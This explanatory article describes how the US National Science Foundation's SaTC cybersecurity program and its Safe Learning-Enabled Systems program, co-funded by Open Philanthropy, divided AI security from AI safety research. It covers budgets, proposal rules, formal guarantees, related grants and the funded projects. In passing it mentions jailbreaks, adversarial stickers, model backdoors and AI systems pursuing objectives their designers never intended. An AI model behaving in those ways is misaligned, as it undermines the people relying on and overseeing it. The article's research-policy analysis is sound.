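# AI security and AI safety at the US National Science Foundation: the SaTC program and the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program with Open Philanthropy

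## The two NSF programs and what each was for

The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the US federal agency that supports basic research and education across the sciences. In February 2023, it opened Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES), a program on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), with two philanthropic organizations as partners. SLES excluded any research on defending AI against attackers. That research already fell under NSF's cybersecurity program, Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC), which listed attacks on machine-learning models among its topics.

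Safety is protection from unintended harm, while security is protection from deliberate harm. A self-driving car that misreads a stop sign because snow covers half of it has a safety problem. If someone put tape on the sign to fool the car, it has a security problem. The software error may be much the same in both cases, which raises the question of how a funding agency could separate the two kinds of research.

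### How NSF turns a solicitation into grants

NSF calls for proposals by publishing a solicitation, which sets a program's scope, budget, eligibility and review criteria. Researchers apply through their institutions, which submit the proposals and receive the money. For both SaTC and SLES, NSF accepted proposals only from US colleges and universities and from nonprofit research organizations, so the companies that build most large AI systems could not apply.

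A program officer at NSF, who is a scientist, engineer or educator, picks outside experts to review each proposal. The SLES solicitation, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), gives the usual number of reviewers as three to ten. They judge every proposal on intellectual merit (what the work could add to knowledge) and broader impacts (what it could do for society). NSF can add criteria for a particular program, and did so for SLES. Proposals reach reviewers only if they meet NSF's requirements, so a solicitation's rules can exclude a project before anyone judges its quality.

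Reviewers advise NSF's program officers, who recommend which proposals to fund. NSF's *How We Make Funding Decisions* lists other considerations that may count in assembling a portfolio of grants, such as a variety of approaches to the same question, or risky work that might transform a field. A well-reviewed proposal can therefore lose to one that fills a gap in the portfolio. If a division director agrees with the program officer's recommendation, it goes to the grants office for a business, financial and policy review. Only an officer there can commit NSF's money. The agency tries to give applicants an answer within six months. The grants office's review generally takes up to 30 days for a university, according to NSF, though it can take longer when a private funder is involved.

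NSF followed that procedure while SLES was taking proposals but has since relaxed it. McKenzie (2026) reported in *FYI science policy briefs* that a December 2025 staff memo lowered the minimum for most grants from three outside reviewers to two reviewers, one of whom may in some cases be an NSF employee.

### Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace

NSF has funded cybersecurity research under several names. Cyber Trust, a predecessor of SaTC, was accepting proposals in 2008 (NSF, *Cyber Trust (CT)*). A later program, Trustworthy Computing, ran until autumn 2011, when NSF replaced it with SaTC (CCC Blog, 2011). In June 2022, NSF celebrated twenty years of its cybersecurity programs at a conference. *Looking Backwards (and Forwards)* is the transcript of a panel there in which researchers discussed the field's history.

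More of NSF joined the program when it was renamed. The agency is divided into directorates, each responsible for a group of disciplines, and until then computer scientists had run its cybersecurity funding largely on their own. *Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC) and Federal Cybersecurity Strategic Plan* (Marzullo, 2012), a talk to the program's grantees by the head of one of NSF's computing divisions, lists the founding members as the computing directorate, the directorates for mathematical and physical sciences and for social, behavioral and economic sciences, and the Office of Cyberinfrastructure. The engineering and education directorates joined a year later. Each member covered its own part of the problem. For instance, mathematicians worked on the theory of cryptography, and economists worked on cyber-insurance and the incentives that lead people to protect or neglect their systems.

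AI was hardly visible at the start. Marzullo's list of sixteen subjects of first-year awards included browsers, medical devices, smart grids and the evasion of censorship, but not machine learning. Campus Technology's *NSF Invests in Cybersecurity Research* (2018) described a new batch of 225 SaTC projects worth $78.2 million. The largest grant went to a Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning based at Penn State, which received $9.98 million, almost exactly what NSF would later plan to spend on all of SLES in a year.

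When SLES opened, SaTC operated under solicitation NSF 22-517, *Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC)*. In it, NSF sought new ways to "protect and defend cyberspace against harmful actions by determined adversaries". Five directorates took part, and the cyberinfrastructure office had by then become part of the computing directorate. Researchers could apply at any time of year for a core research project, an education project, or help moving finished research into practical use.

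NSF planned to spend about $69 million a year on roughly 90 awards:

- 45 Small grants, of up to $600,000 over three years;
- 30 Medium grants, of $600,001 to $1.2 million over four years;
- 15 education grants, of up to $400,000 over three years, or $500,000 where a cybersecurity specialist and an education researcher worked together.

If every grant is counted at its ceiling (the lower one for education), the total is exactly $69 million. The figure appears to be a plan based on maximum grants, and actual spending could differ. The plan had changed little since the solicitation for fiscal year 2019, also titled *Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC)*, in which NSF expected to spend $68 million a year on 93 awards.

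### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

NSF posted the SLES solicitation, NSF 23-562, on February 27, 2023, with deadlines of May 26, 2023 and January 16, 2024. A learning-enabled system is one with machine-learning components, such as a self-driving car or a chatbot. NSF meant the term to include systems used in medicine, criminal justice and finance, vehicles and other machines, and general-purpose models that other people adapt to many uses.

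NSF planned to fund the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program for two fiscal years, at $10 million a year, and to make about nine awards each year. Up to five awards at each deadline were to be Foundation grants, worth at most $800,000 over three years. Up to four were to be Synergy grants, worth between $800,001 and $1.5 million over four years. Applicants for Synergy grants had to plan experiments on an actual learning-enabled system.

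NSF's stated objective was foundational research leading to learning-enabled systems "in which safety is ensured with high levels of confidence". NSF began its case with how developers ordinarily test a model, which is to run it on a fixed set of examples and count the errors. A good score is evidence of how the model behaves in similar conditions, but it gives limited assurance about new situations. Proving that the system behaves safely on every possible input would solve this problem, but NSF conceded that such a proof may be impossible.

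So the agency asked for something in between. Researchers would establish the safety guarantee against test data generated systematically from realistic but suitably pessimistic operating environments. Because nobody can foresee every hazard, they would also need better ways to monitor deployed systems for strange behavior. In some cases, NSF added, researchers might have to reverse-engineer a trained model's internal logic to find behavior that testing from the outside would miss, and perhaps alter that logic directly.

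NSF was worried about both obvious failures, such as a wrong prediction or a crash, and silent ones. A model may report unjustified high confidence because its inputs differ from its training data, a difference known as distribution shift. Or a system may competently achieve an objective that its designers never intended. This last problem is central to AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and is very different from the broken sensors and software bugs of traditional safety engineering.

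NSF also defined what would count as success. Developers of future learning-enabled systems should be able to explain informally why a system can be deployed safely in unpredictable environments, and back the explanation with rigorous evidence that the system meets precise safety specifications. The developer of a medical model, for example, would need both rigorous evidence about the model and an explanation of how that evidence relates to patients. This test is demanding, and it is hard to apply to a two-year program because it depends on what developers do later, many of them at companies that could not apply for the money.

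Three divisions of the computing directorate ran SLES, and all three also took part in SaTC. But none of the four program officers NSF named as contacts for SLES was among the eighteen it named for SaTC.

The two outside partners were Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization since renamed Coefficient Giving, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Good Ventures was Open Philanthropy's main funder.

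### Comparing the budgets

SaTC covers all of cybersecurity, from cryptography and tamper-proof chips to online fraud. AI and data science share one of the sixteen topic areas in its 2022 solicitation, and some of the work in that area uses machine learning to protect other things rather than protecting machine learning itself. The planned budgets, $69 million a year for SaTC and $10 million for SLES, therefore do not show that NSF valued AI security about seven times as highly as AI safety.

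There is also more than one figure for SaTC, because NSF uses the name for a wider area of investment. NSF's *Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC)*, a chapter of a budget request, reports spending of $139.31 million on this area in fiscal year 2021. Of that, $70.81 million came from the computing directorate and $59.99 million from the education directorate. The total includes CyberCorps, a scholarship scheme for future cybersecurity workers, so comparing SLES with it partly means comparing SLES with student aid.

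NSF does not appear to have published a figure for AI's share of SaTC funding. The closest official figure is in the National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024), a report to Congress on federal computing research. NSF spent $114.8 million on cybersecurity and privacy research in fiscal year 2023, of which $24.1 million, or about 21 percent, counted as AI. If the same share applied to the $69 million in the SaTC solicitation, AI would have received about $14 million a year, not far from the SLES budget.

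That is a rough guess and could be too high or too low. The $114.8 million covers all of NSF, not just SaTC. NITRD, the federal program that coordinates computing research, has agencies report a project under AI if AI is its main emphasis, and gives "cybersecurity challenges unique to AI" as an example. A project on fooling image classifiers might therefore be counted in the $537.7 million that NSF reported under AI rather than in the $24.1 million. The $24.1 million may also include projects that use AI to detect network intruders.

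The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* estimated that 10 to 15 percent of the AI money from NSF's computing directorate went to "trustworthy AI", meaning research on interpretability, robustness, fairness and privacy. Robustness received the most, about 6 percent. The estimate came from a search of NSF's award database for the directorate's AI grants, with 100 abstracts drawn at random for each fiscal year from 2018 to 2022. Abstracts that were not really about AI were discarded, and the rest were sorted by hand. *Trust Issues* warned that the sorting relied heavily on individual judgment and noted that NSF had offered no overview of its own.

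The Federation of American Scientists' estimate suggests that research of this kind was a modest part of NSF's AI funding before SLES existed. The estimate cannot be used to separate safety from security, because the Federation put work on distribution shift and work on adversarial inputs (inputs designed to make a model fail) into a single category, "robustness/safety". NSF invited work on distribution shift into SLES but excluded work on adversarial inputs.

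## How the program rules separated security from safety

SaTC and SLES applicants had to start from different descriptions of what could go wrong. In its 2022 SaTC rules, NSF asked applicants to describe clearly either a threat model or the specific risks to privacy, security or trustworthy cyberspace that their research addressed. A threat model states who might attack a system, what they want and what they can do. For a self-driving car, it might describe a vandal who can test tape patterns on a copy of the car's software and put tape on a stop sign, but cannot touch the car.

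NSF asked SLES applicants for environmental assumptions, meaning the operating conditions under which their safety claim would hold. For the same car, these might be daylight, moderate rain and signs that are at least half visible, none of which involves an attacker.

### What applicants had to show

NSF also wanted SaTC applicants to discuss the broadly applicable theories and methods they would develop, and the trade-offs and risks of their plans. It discouraged projects that dealt with a single vulnerability without advancing security science. It also discouraged research mainly on attack techniques if the work could damage existing infrastructure or conflict with the law or ethics.

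The SLES requirements were more detailed. NSF required applicants to justify their choice of machine-learning components, state in plain English what end-to-end safety meant for the system, and explain why that safety property was critical. Applicants also needed at least partly automated or interactive techniques for establishing how far the system had the property, and a plan to validate those techniques through rigorous simulation, prototyping and integration with an actual system, which could be a small-scale version.

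Applicants had to set all this out in four labeled sections: Components, Rationale, Safety Plan and Validation. NSF said it would return a proposal without review if any section was missing, and reviewers used the same four headings as extra criteria. None of the four required applicants to describe an attacker.

NSF ruled four kinds of proposal out of scope for SLES:

- those applying existing machine-learning methods without dealing with safety characteristics such as robustness, uncertainty, rare extreme events and changing conditions;
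- those about learning-enabled systems that did not also focus on the systems' safety;
- those that would make a system safer mainly as a by-product of better ordinary performance, such as higher accuracy on standard tasks;
- "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries".

The first three exclusions keep out work that has little to do with safety. The fourth excludes work that is relevant to safety, because an attack on a car's software can injure people just as an accident can. NSF gave no reason for this exclusion in the solicitation and did not define what counts as an adversary. SLES projects could still address problems caused by people who meant no harm, since NSF listed "reliability under human error" among its notions of safety.

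### How SaTC's AI topic changed

SaTC had no matching exclusion for accidents in 2022, and its AI topic went well beyond attacks. NSF named adversarial machine learning, the study of deliberate attacks on learned models and defenses against them. It also named privacy attacks such as membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. In the same paragraph, NSF invited formal methods for verifying the security and privacy of AI components, and work on trust in AI as it relates to interpretability, fairness and bias.

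NSF also wanted interpretability research from SLES, meaning work that tries to explain how a model reaches its outputs. A researcher studying how a network recognizes stop signs could plausibly have applied to either program. The SaTC application would have needed a link to security, privacy or trust, but it could have named a specific risk instead of an attacker.

In the next version of the SaTC rules, NSF 24-504, NSF kept the threat-model requirement and added one sentence to the AI topic. The new sentence covered using generative AI to improve security, the risks it poses to security, and the security of generative AI systems.

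In December 2024, NSF's *Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace (SaTC 2.0)* made a larger change by replacing the long list of topics with five broad ones. The new topics were "Cybersecurity and artificial intelligence," computing and communication systems, foundations, human aspects, and information ecosystems. The examples under the AI heading were attacks on AI systems, attackers' use of AI, the responsible use of AI against attacks, and privacy-preserving machine learning. Interpretability and fairness no longer appeared there, although NSF told applicants not to feel bound by its categories. *NSF Releases Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace 2.0 Solicitation* (2024), from the government relations firm Lewis-Burke Associates, noted that the engineering directorate had also dropped out.

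NSF now defined trust as confidence that cyberspace is secure, private and resilient, especially against people who mean harm. It encouraged researchers whose main contribution was to reliability or resilience, with no malicious or deceptive threat involved, to consider other programs. It suggested three:

- CISE Core, the computing directorate's general research program;
- Formal Methods in the Field, for the practical use of mathematical techniques that check whether systems are correct;
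- Cyber-Physical Systems, for machines and infrastructure under computer control.

The list did not include SLES, whose last deadline had passed and whose program page NSF has since archived. The list was not exhaustive, but none of its three programs is specifically about AI safety. A researcher working on accidental AI failures therefore had a weaker case for SaTC funding than in 2022 and could no longer apply to SLES instead. SaTC 2.0 remains active, though NSF no longer accepts education proposals for it.

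### Two kinds of guarantee

Environmental assumptions and threat models lead to different mathematical claims. Let D be the operating conditions a system will meet, weighted by how often each occurs, and let x be one condition drawn at random from D. A typical safety claim limits the probability of failure to some small number ε:

P(the system fails on x) ≤ ε, with x drawn from D

For a security claim, let A be the set of attacks that the threat model allows, and let L(a) be the harm that attack a causes. The claim limits the worst result to some level τ:

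max L(a) ≤ τ, over every attack a in A

If L(a) is 1 when an attack succeeds and 0 when it fails, then τ = 0 means no attack in A succeeds. The formula does not include how often each attack occurs, because an attacker can pick whichever works best.

Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, describe the same difference in how researchers build systems. To prevent accidents, researchers usually train a model to minimize its average loss (a measure of its errors), whereas to prevent attacks, they try to minimize the largest loss an adversary could cause. Enough data on past accidents can give a reasonable estimate of how often a system will fail, apart from rare surprises. Past attacks are a poorer guide because attackers change their methods.

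As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a sign reader fails on 1 in 10,000 random foggy images, or 0.01 percent. If the safety limit is 0.1 percent, the reader passes with a tenfold margin. Now suppose that someone can run 10,000 independent foggy images through a copy of the software. The probability of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.63

or about 63 percent. With 30,000 images, it rises to about 95 percent.

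A fleet of cars that passes 10,000 foggy signs also has a 63 percent chance of at least one failure. But the fleet may never meet the exact image that caused the failure again, whereas an attacker can save it and reuse it. Qi and colleagues give the example of a failure that happens by accident one time in a million, but that an attacker who controls the conditions that cause it can trigger every time.

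How much the attacker gains depends on the threat model. Someone who can feed images directly into the car's software can use the saved image at will, but someone standing at the roadside would have to recreate the fog.

The two claims can also be nearly the same. If researchers prove that the reader works on every image in some set, the proof holds no matter who chooses the image, so it covers any attacker limited to that set. NSF accepted mathematical guarantees in SLES proposals, and it wanted pessimistic operating environments, which push safety testing toward bad cases. An SLES team could therefore have produced a security result without mentioning an adversary.

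### Six cases

Only some research falls clearly on one side of the rules. The answers in the table below are inferences from NSF's wording. In the table, a jailbreak is an input designed to get a chatbot past its safety training, while a plain harmful request asks for something dangerous without any trick.

| Problem a proposal might address | SLES | SaTC under the 2022 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Fog hides part of a stop sign | In scope | Probably out of scope |
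| Someone places stickers on the sign to fool the car | Excluded | In scope |
| Someone carelessly sprays graffiti on the sign | Probably in scope | Unclear |
| A chatbot invents a drug dose | In scope | Unclear |
| A user jailbreaks the chatbot | Excluded | In scope |
| A user makes a plain harmful request | Unclear | Unclear |

Graffiti on a sign is hard to classify as a security or safety problem because it can look exactly like a sticker attack. A researcher who wants systems that read signs to cope with any mark could apply to SLES by presenting the marks as an unfamiliar operating condition, or to SaTC by presenting whoever makes them as an attacker, and might run the same experiments either way.

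The invented drug dose is easier to classify. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) treats wrong medical advice that results from limited training data as a safety failure, and NSF included both medical systems and general-purpose models in SLES. SaTC's 2022 interest in trust might also have covered such a project if the applicant tied it to explainability. Under SaTC 2.0, NSF would probably have directed the project to another program because it involved no malicious threat.

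A plain harmful request is the hardest case to classify. The user may well be malicious but is not tampering with the chatbot, and the people who need protection are members of the public. It is unclear whether teaching the chatbot to refuse counts as "securing" it against an adversary. Qi and colleagues class such refusals as alignment, which they list under safety. Lin and colleagues put avoiding "inherently harmful instructions" under safety, but put preventing deliberate misuse to write disinformation or malicious code under security, so a request for malicious code could fall under either.

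Intent can be unclear too. Qi and colleagues point to casual users who type adversarial inputs out of curiosity or for fun, and give the failure of Microsoft's chatbot Tay as an example. It is also unclear from the SLES exclusion whether researchers could use a simulated adversary purely as a testing tool, though NSF did fund CRASH, a project that stress-tests self-driving software with adversarial scenarios.

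### Whether to separate the research

Lin and colleagues at Ohio State University argue for a clear boundary between security and safety, based on intent. They use an example from communications to explain why the distinction matters.

Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line. She attaches a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, and Bob repeats the calculation on what he receives. If noise has changed the message, the two numbers will almost certainly differ. But the checksum does not stop Eve, who alters the message on purpose, because she can calculate a new checksum for her version. Against Eve, Alice needs a message authentication code, which is calculated from both the message and a secret key that only she and Bob know. Without the key, Eve cannot produce a valid code. Bob receives an altered message in both cases, but the first remedy comes from error detection and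 the second from cryptography.

Lin and colleagues think a clear distinction would help funding agencies and philanthropic foundations decide how much to spend on each kind of risk. NSF and its partners faced this choice. Money for "AI safety" in general could all go to one kind of work without anyone deciding that it should.

The boundary is less clear in machine learning than in the checksum example. Cryptographers use different tools against Eve and against noise, but researchers who want a sign reader to withstand both fog and stickers often work on the model's robustness in either case. Lin and colleagues themselves say that techniques for general robustness can help with both.

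Qi and colleagues argue that risk management has to include safety and security explicitly. They quote the SLES exclusion to show how funders divide the two, and contrast it with a Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency program that funded defenses against attacks on AI. Their main argument is that safety measures can fail under attack. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, which works reasonably well when the requests are plain, but a determined user will try a jailbreak. Protecting the public then depends on protecting the refusal mechanism, which is a security problem.

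They also worry that security will be overlooked when people use "safety" loosely. Academics might call for AI safety rules and assume these cover attacks, while policymakers read the term narrowly and leave attacks out. Something similar happened with medical devices. US regulators already had a risk management framework for device safety, but in 2014 they had to issue separate guidance to make sure manufacturers considered cybersecurity, and Congress legislated on the matter in 2022. Qi and colleagues found 299 uses of "safety" and five of "security" in one of Meta's 2023 reports on its Llama language models, none of them about attacks on AI.

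The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Lin and colleagues accept that attackers can disable safety measures, and they cite Qi and colleagues in support of managing both risks together. They would keep the definitions separate but have the specialists work together when they design, test and monitor a system. Qi and colleagues keep separate lists of safety and security problems and agree that the two require different expertise, but they argue that even under a strict division, someone has to be responsible for the connections between them.

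Some of those connections are conflicts. Qi and colleagues cite evidence that adversarial training, which prepares a model for attacks by training it on them, can lower its accuracy on ordinary inputs. They also cite findings of a trade-off between resisting attacks and coping with natural changes in the data. A sign reader trained to resist stickers might therefore do worse in fog. Conversely, a defense that attackers have already beaten may still make a model more robust to ordinary image corruption. Security reviewers might dismiss that defense because one successful attack is enough to discredit it, which is a reason to have safety reviewers judge it separately. But a team that proposed studying attacks in order to measure both effects would have risked exclusion from SLES.

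The problem is more with how NSF drew the boundary than with having two programs. NSF could have kept the SLES money for research on accidental failures and still allowed projects on how defenses against attackers affect those failures.

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) reject the narrow definition. They count any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems as AI safety research, including work on adversarial robustness. They mainly object to reserving the term for future catastrophes, but by their definition NSF excluded part of AI safety from its AI safety program. They argue that a field's boundaries affect whom researchers work with and which problems they take seriously, especially once funding bodies adopt those boundaries. Lin and colleagues accept that a broad meaning can be useful in public discussion and high-level policy,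 but they want people to use the narrower one when choosing methods and defenses.

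## What Open Philanthropy paid for and what it could decide

Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for SLES, and NSF was to pass the money on to research projects. The grant was part of Open Philanthropy's work on potential risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy usually said it "recommended" grants because its staff investigated them and advised donors, chiefly Good Ventures.

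The solicitation does not break down the $20 million SLES budget by funder, but Open Philanthropy's $5 million was probably part of it. If so, Open Philanthropy supplied a quarter of the money and NSF supplied the rest.

### Who decided what

The solicitation followed about a year of negotiation, which was probably the partners' main chance to shape SLES because NSF kept control of everything afterward. One early supporter of the program called Open Philanthropy's money essential to it, but this is hard to check because NSF might have started a smaller program alone.

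| Stage | NSF | Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rules | Published the solicitation | Shared the program's stated goals; their part in the wording is unclear |
| Applications | Checked that proposals met the rules | Employees could not take part, even unpaid |
| Review | Chose the reviewers and ran the process | Could observe, and could see proposal information, unattributed reviews and panel summaries |
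| Awards | Made the decisions | Had no vote |
| Research | Collected annual and final reports | Received information from those reports |

The ban on Open Philanthropy employees also covered letters of support. Otherwise, an employee could have backed a proposal and then watched the reviewers discuss it.

As observers, the partners could learn why a panel liked or disliked a proposal, but not who wrote each review. This would have helped them judge whether NSF's reviewers shared their concerns. They could not overrule a panel they disagreed with, and their remaining leverage was the choice of whether to pay for another program.

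The partners therefore could not reinstate a proposal that NSF rejected for dealing with adversaries. They may have had a say in the decision to exclude such proposals, but there appears to be no public record of who suggested it. NSF could have wanted to avoid duplicating SaTC, or the partners could have wanted to spend their money on problems that SaTC did not cover.

### Whether NSF was the right route

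In early 2022, about a year before SLES opened, people concerned about AI risk debated whether to seek NSF money. NSF had asked the public to suggest topics for its Convergence Accelerator, a program for turning research into practical uses, and one group organized responses in favor of AI safety. The debate was about that program, but most of the arguments also apply to SLES.

Supporters cared about academic standing at least as much as money. Universities recognize NSF grants as a credential, so the grants could bring many more able people to AI safety. Policymakers might also take the research more seriously if it had a credible public funder.

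Critics replied that AI safety already had more money than good applicants. They argued that private funders could pay quickly and have specialists choose projects, whereas NSF's reviewers might have impressive qualifications but little understanding of the risks. They expected established academics to relabel their existing research as safety. One critic said that researchers who had taken government money generally regretted it because it distorted their work, but this is weak evidence because the critic was reporting it secondhand and named nobody.

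The SLES rules partly supported the hope of building a field. NSF wanted to create a community of researchers, so it planned an annual meeting for the leaders of funded projects and encouraged their students to attend. It also limited each researcher to one proposal per deadline and two awards over the life of the program, which prevented a few well-known people from leading most of the projects.

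But the critics also had reason to worry about selection. None of NSF's four extra review criteria mentioned advanced AI. A project on road-sign recognition for cars could satisfy all four and have little bearing on AI systems that pursue goals nobody gave them, the risk that Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) puts first. NSF's SLES solicitation mentioned unintended objectives but did not require applicants to study them.

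NSF was also slower. SLES applicants wrote a project description of up to 15 pages, and NSF aimed to decide within six months. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy asked for a 300-word expression of interest and expected to reply within two weeks. Applicants invited to send a full proposal could expect a decision about two months after submitting it. Graduate students and people who wanted to start a new research organization could apply to this call.

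Another difference was overhead, the share of a grant that pays for a university's buildings and administration. In 2025, Open Philanthropy limited it to 10 percent of a project's direct costs, while NSF set no special limit for SLES. If a university charged a hypothetical 50 percent on all direct costs, an $800,000 SLES grant would pay for about $533,000 of research, compared with about $727,000 under Open Philanthropy's limit.

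The match from NSF could still have made the grant worthwhile. If Open Philanthropy valued only a quarter of the research in a $20 million program, its $5 million would have supported $5 million of work it valued. With the overhead rates in the example, the break-even share rises to about a third:

(5 ÷ 1.1) ÷ (20 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 0.34

This calculation assumes that NSF would not otherwise have spent its $15 million on similar research. It also leaves out academic standing, which supporters considered a large part of the benefit.

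The argument that AI safety had plenty of money was also inconclusive. In 2022, supporters warned that the surplus might not last. In 2025, Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million on its call for technical safety proposals and had more available if it received enough good applications. A shortage of good proposals still seems to have limited its spending, which is a reason both to recruit new researchers through NSF and to doubt that NSF would find enough of them.

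### Research that might speed up AI

The publication of the SLES rules in 2023 started a separate dispute. Some people who work on AI safety worry that research meant to make AI safer can also make it more powerful, and they want funders to avoid projects where this effect is large.

Readers disagreed about NSF's rule against projects that would improve safety mainly through better accuracy or other standard performance measures. Some took it to exclude research likely to speed up AI capabilities. Others read it much more narrowly. They pointed out that a project revealing how a model works could still qualify, even if it turned out to be more useful for building stronger models than for making them safe, because its safety benefits would not depend on better accuracy.

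The narrower reading fits the text better, because NSF's rule concerned how a project would improve safety, not what else people might do with the results. The agency even invited "methods for improving the performance by directly adapting the systems' internal logic". To screen out research with dangerous side effects, SLES would have needed a different rule and reviewers who could predict those effects.

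### The National Academies study

Open Philanthropy also recommended $309,441 to the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US on scientific questions, for research on machine learning in safety-critical environments. The project's page, *Using Machine Learning in Safety-Critical Applications*, lists Open Philanthropy as the only sponsor. The study was to consider how to test systems that include machine learning, how robust they are compared with other certified systems, and how to monitor them in use. None of its eight published questions mentions attackers.

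The resulting report was the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), written by a committee led by George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania. The committee proposed a research agenda for bringing machine learning and safety engineering together. In the preface, it acknowledged that security overlaps with safety but left it out as "another rich topic that deserves its own investigation."

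Open Philanthropy had therefore helped pay for two AI safety projects that left out security. This is only weak evidence that it wanted safety and security kept separate. The committee also left out a full treatment of the human role in safety, for much the same reason, so it may have been trying to keep the study manageable. Leaving a topic out of one report also harms researchers less than leaving it out of a grant program, since readers can look elsewhere.

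### Open Philanthropy's own security grants

Open Philanthropy did not apply the SLES boundary to its own grants. It recommended $100,000 to Stanford University for machine learning security research by Professor Dan Boneh and Florian Tramèr, then his PhD student. Open Philanthropy expected excellent work of this kind "to be very important for AI safety".

It reasoned that security researchers study the worst that a trained model can do. Someone who deliberately searches for failures may find one that ordinary testing misses, and a model that withstands the search is more likely to behave properly in new conditions. On this view, attacks are useful for testing safety even if no real attacker appears.

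Open Philanthropy also recommended $150,000 to the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning for work led by Gary McGraw. McGraw's team planned to classify known attacks on machine learning and analyze the risks in how developers build these systems. The project is closer to traditional security research than the one funded by the Stanford grant, and Open Philanthropy said it hoped to advance the field of machine learning security.

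Other grants funded research on adversarial robustness, or resistance to adversarial inputs. Cihang Xie at the University of California, Santa Cruz, received support for this work in January 2021. Good Ventures' *University of California Santa Cruz — Adversarial Robustness Research (2023)* (2023) dates a second award to January 2023, one month before NSF published the SLES rules. According to Good Ventures' *Arizona State University — Adversarial Robustness Research* (2022), Chaowei Xiao received $200,000 in August 2022 and later took the remaining $180,707 to the University of Wisconsin-Madison. Open Philanthropy was therefore supporting research on adversaries during the same period that SLES excluded it.

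| Recipient | Lead researcher | Amount | Funder's record |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Stanford University | Dan Boneh | $100,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Berryville Institute | Gary McGraw | $150,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| UC Santa Cruz, first grant | Cihang Xie | $265,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| UC Santa Cruz, later grant | Cihang Xie | $114,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| UC Berkeley | David Wagner | $330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
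| University of Washington | Ludwig Schmidt | $730,000 | Good Ventures |
| Carnegie Mellon University | Zico Kolter | $330,000 | Good Ventures |
| Arizona State University | Chaowei Xiao | $200,000 | Good Ventures |

These eight grants total $2,219,000, equal to about 44 percent of what Open Philanthropy recommended for SLES, and there may be others. The stated purpose of four of them (the first Santa Cruz grant and those to Berkeley, Washington and Carnegie Mellon) was to study adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety". Given these grants, Open Philanthropy probably did not consider the excluded research irrelevant to safety. It may still have wanted SLES to concentrate on something else, particularly as it could fund security researchers directly.

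### Where funders draw the line now

Open Philanthropy's 2025 call included research on attackers. Its first group of topics was "Adversarial machine learning", and one suggested project was to build harder tests of whether attackers can get AI agents to do harmful things. For work on jailbreaks, Open Philanthropy's accompanying guide, *TAIS RFP* (2025), stated a preference for studying failures that nobody is trying to cause, though this still left room for a strong security proposal. The guide called the study of such failures "safety" and the study of deliberate attacks "security", a distinction similar to the one in NSF's rules.

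The guide also covered backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and experiments in which researchers treat the AI system as a possible adversary. These experiments have a threat model but no human attacker, so it is unclear whether NSF would have accepted them under SLES.

Applications for that call have closed. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has an open program to strengthen fields including information security, but the program mainly supports training and other ways of building expertise rather than direct research.

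Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* describes a fund of more than $10 million, supported by AI companies and philanthropists, for "AI safety and security research". The fund's scope can include defense against attackers, but its cybersecurity call, AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024), was mostly about how people might use AI to carry out cyberattacks.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has separate programs for misalignment and for defense against outside attackers. Its Alignment Project covers safety and security risks "from misaligned AI systems", according to the institute's *Our priority research areas*, so it isn't meant for work on outside attackers. Researchers doing that work could apply instead to the Challenge Fund, which the institute's *Grants* describes as supporting stronger protections against people who manipulate AI systems or bypass their safeguards.

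## Which projects were funded and whether the separation held

NSF announced the first SLES awards on October 31, 2023. It gave $10.9 million to 11 projects, slightly more money and projects than it had planned for the year. Projects received about $990,000 on average, though several teams split their award among two or three universities.

The table groups the projects by subject, using the short summaries that NSF published.

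| Subject | Institutions | Planned work |
|---|---|---|
| Robots and vehicles | Princeton | Monitor self-driving cars and home robots, and intervene when necessary |
| Robots and vehicles | Virginia | Stress-test self-driving software and fix the failures |
| Robots and vehicles | Nebraska-Lincoln, Augusta | Assess the safety of autonomous systems in uncertain environments |
| Robots and vehicles | Illinois, South Carolina | Help autonomous systems adapt to unexpected changes and obstacles |
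| Robots and vehicles | Pennsylvania, UC Berkeley | Link the design of a system to what it learns in use |
| Robots and vehicles | Pennsylvania | Train robots under precise safety constraints |
| Power systems | Virginia Tech, UC Berkeley | Keep learning-enabled power systems safe during rare events |
| Reinforcement learning | Michigan, Arizona State, Ohio State | Provide safety guarantees for systems that learn by trial and error |
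| Unfamiliar data | Wisconsin-Madison | Detect inputs unlike those a model normally meets |
| Generative AI | Harvard | Give mathematical assurance that models keep to their intended behavior |
| Generative AI | UCLA, Illinois | Verify and enforce safety limits on what models generate |

Only two of the 11 projects were mainly about generative AI. One reason may be timing, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the first SLES proposals were due the following May. Another may be the researchers' backgrounds. According to *Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025), the report of a workshop for the program's grantees, most SLES investigators came from control theory (the mathematics of steering machines), cyber-physical systems or formal methods.

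Critics of NSF funding had predicted that established academics would relabel their existing research as AI safety. The grantees' backgrounds fit that prediction but don't confirm it, because researchers in their fields were trying to prove that machines behave safely long before SLES existed, and NSF had asked for that kind of evidence.

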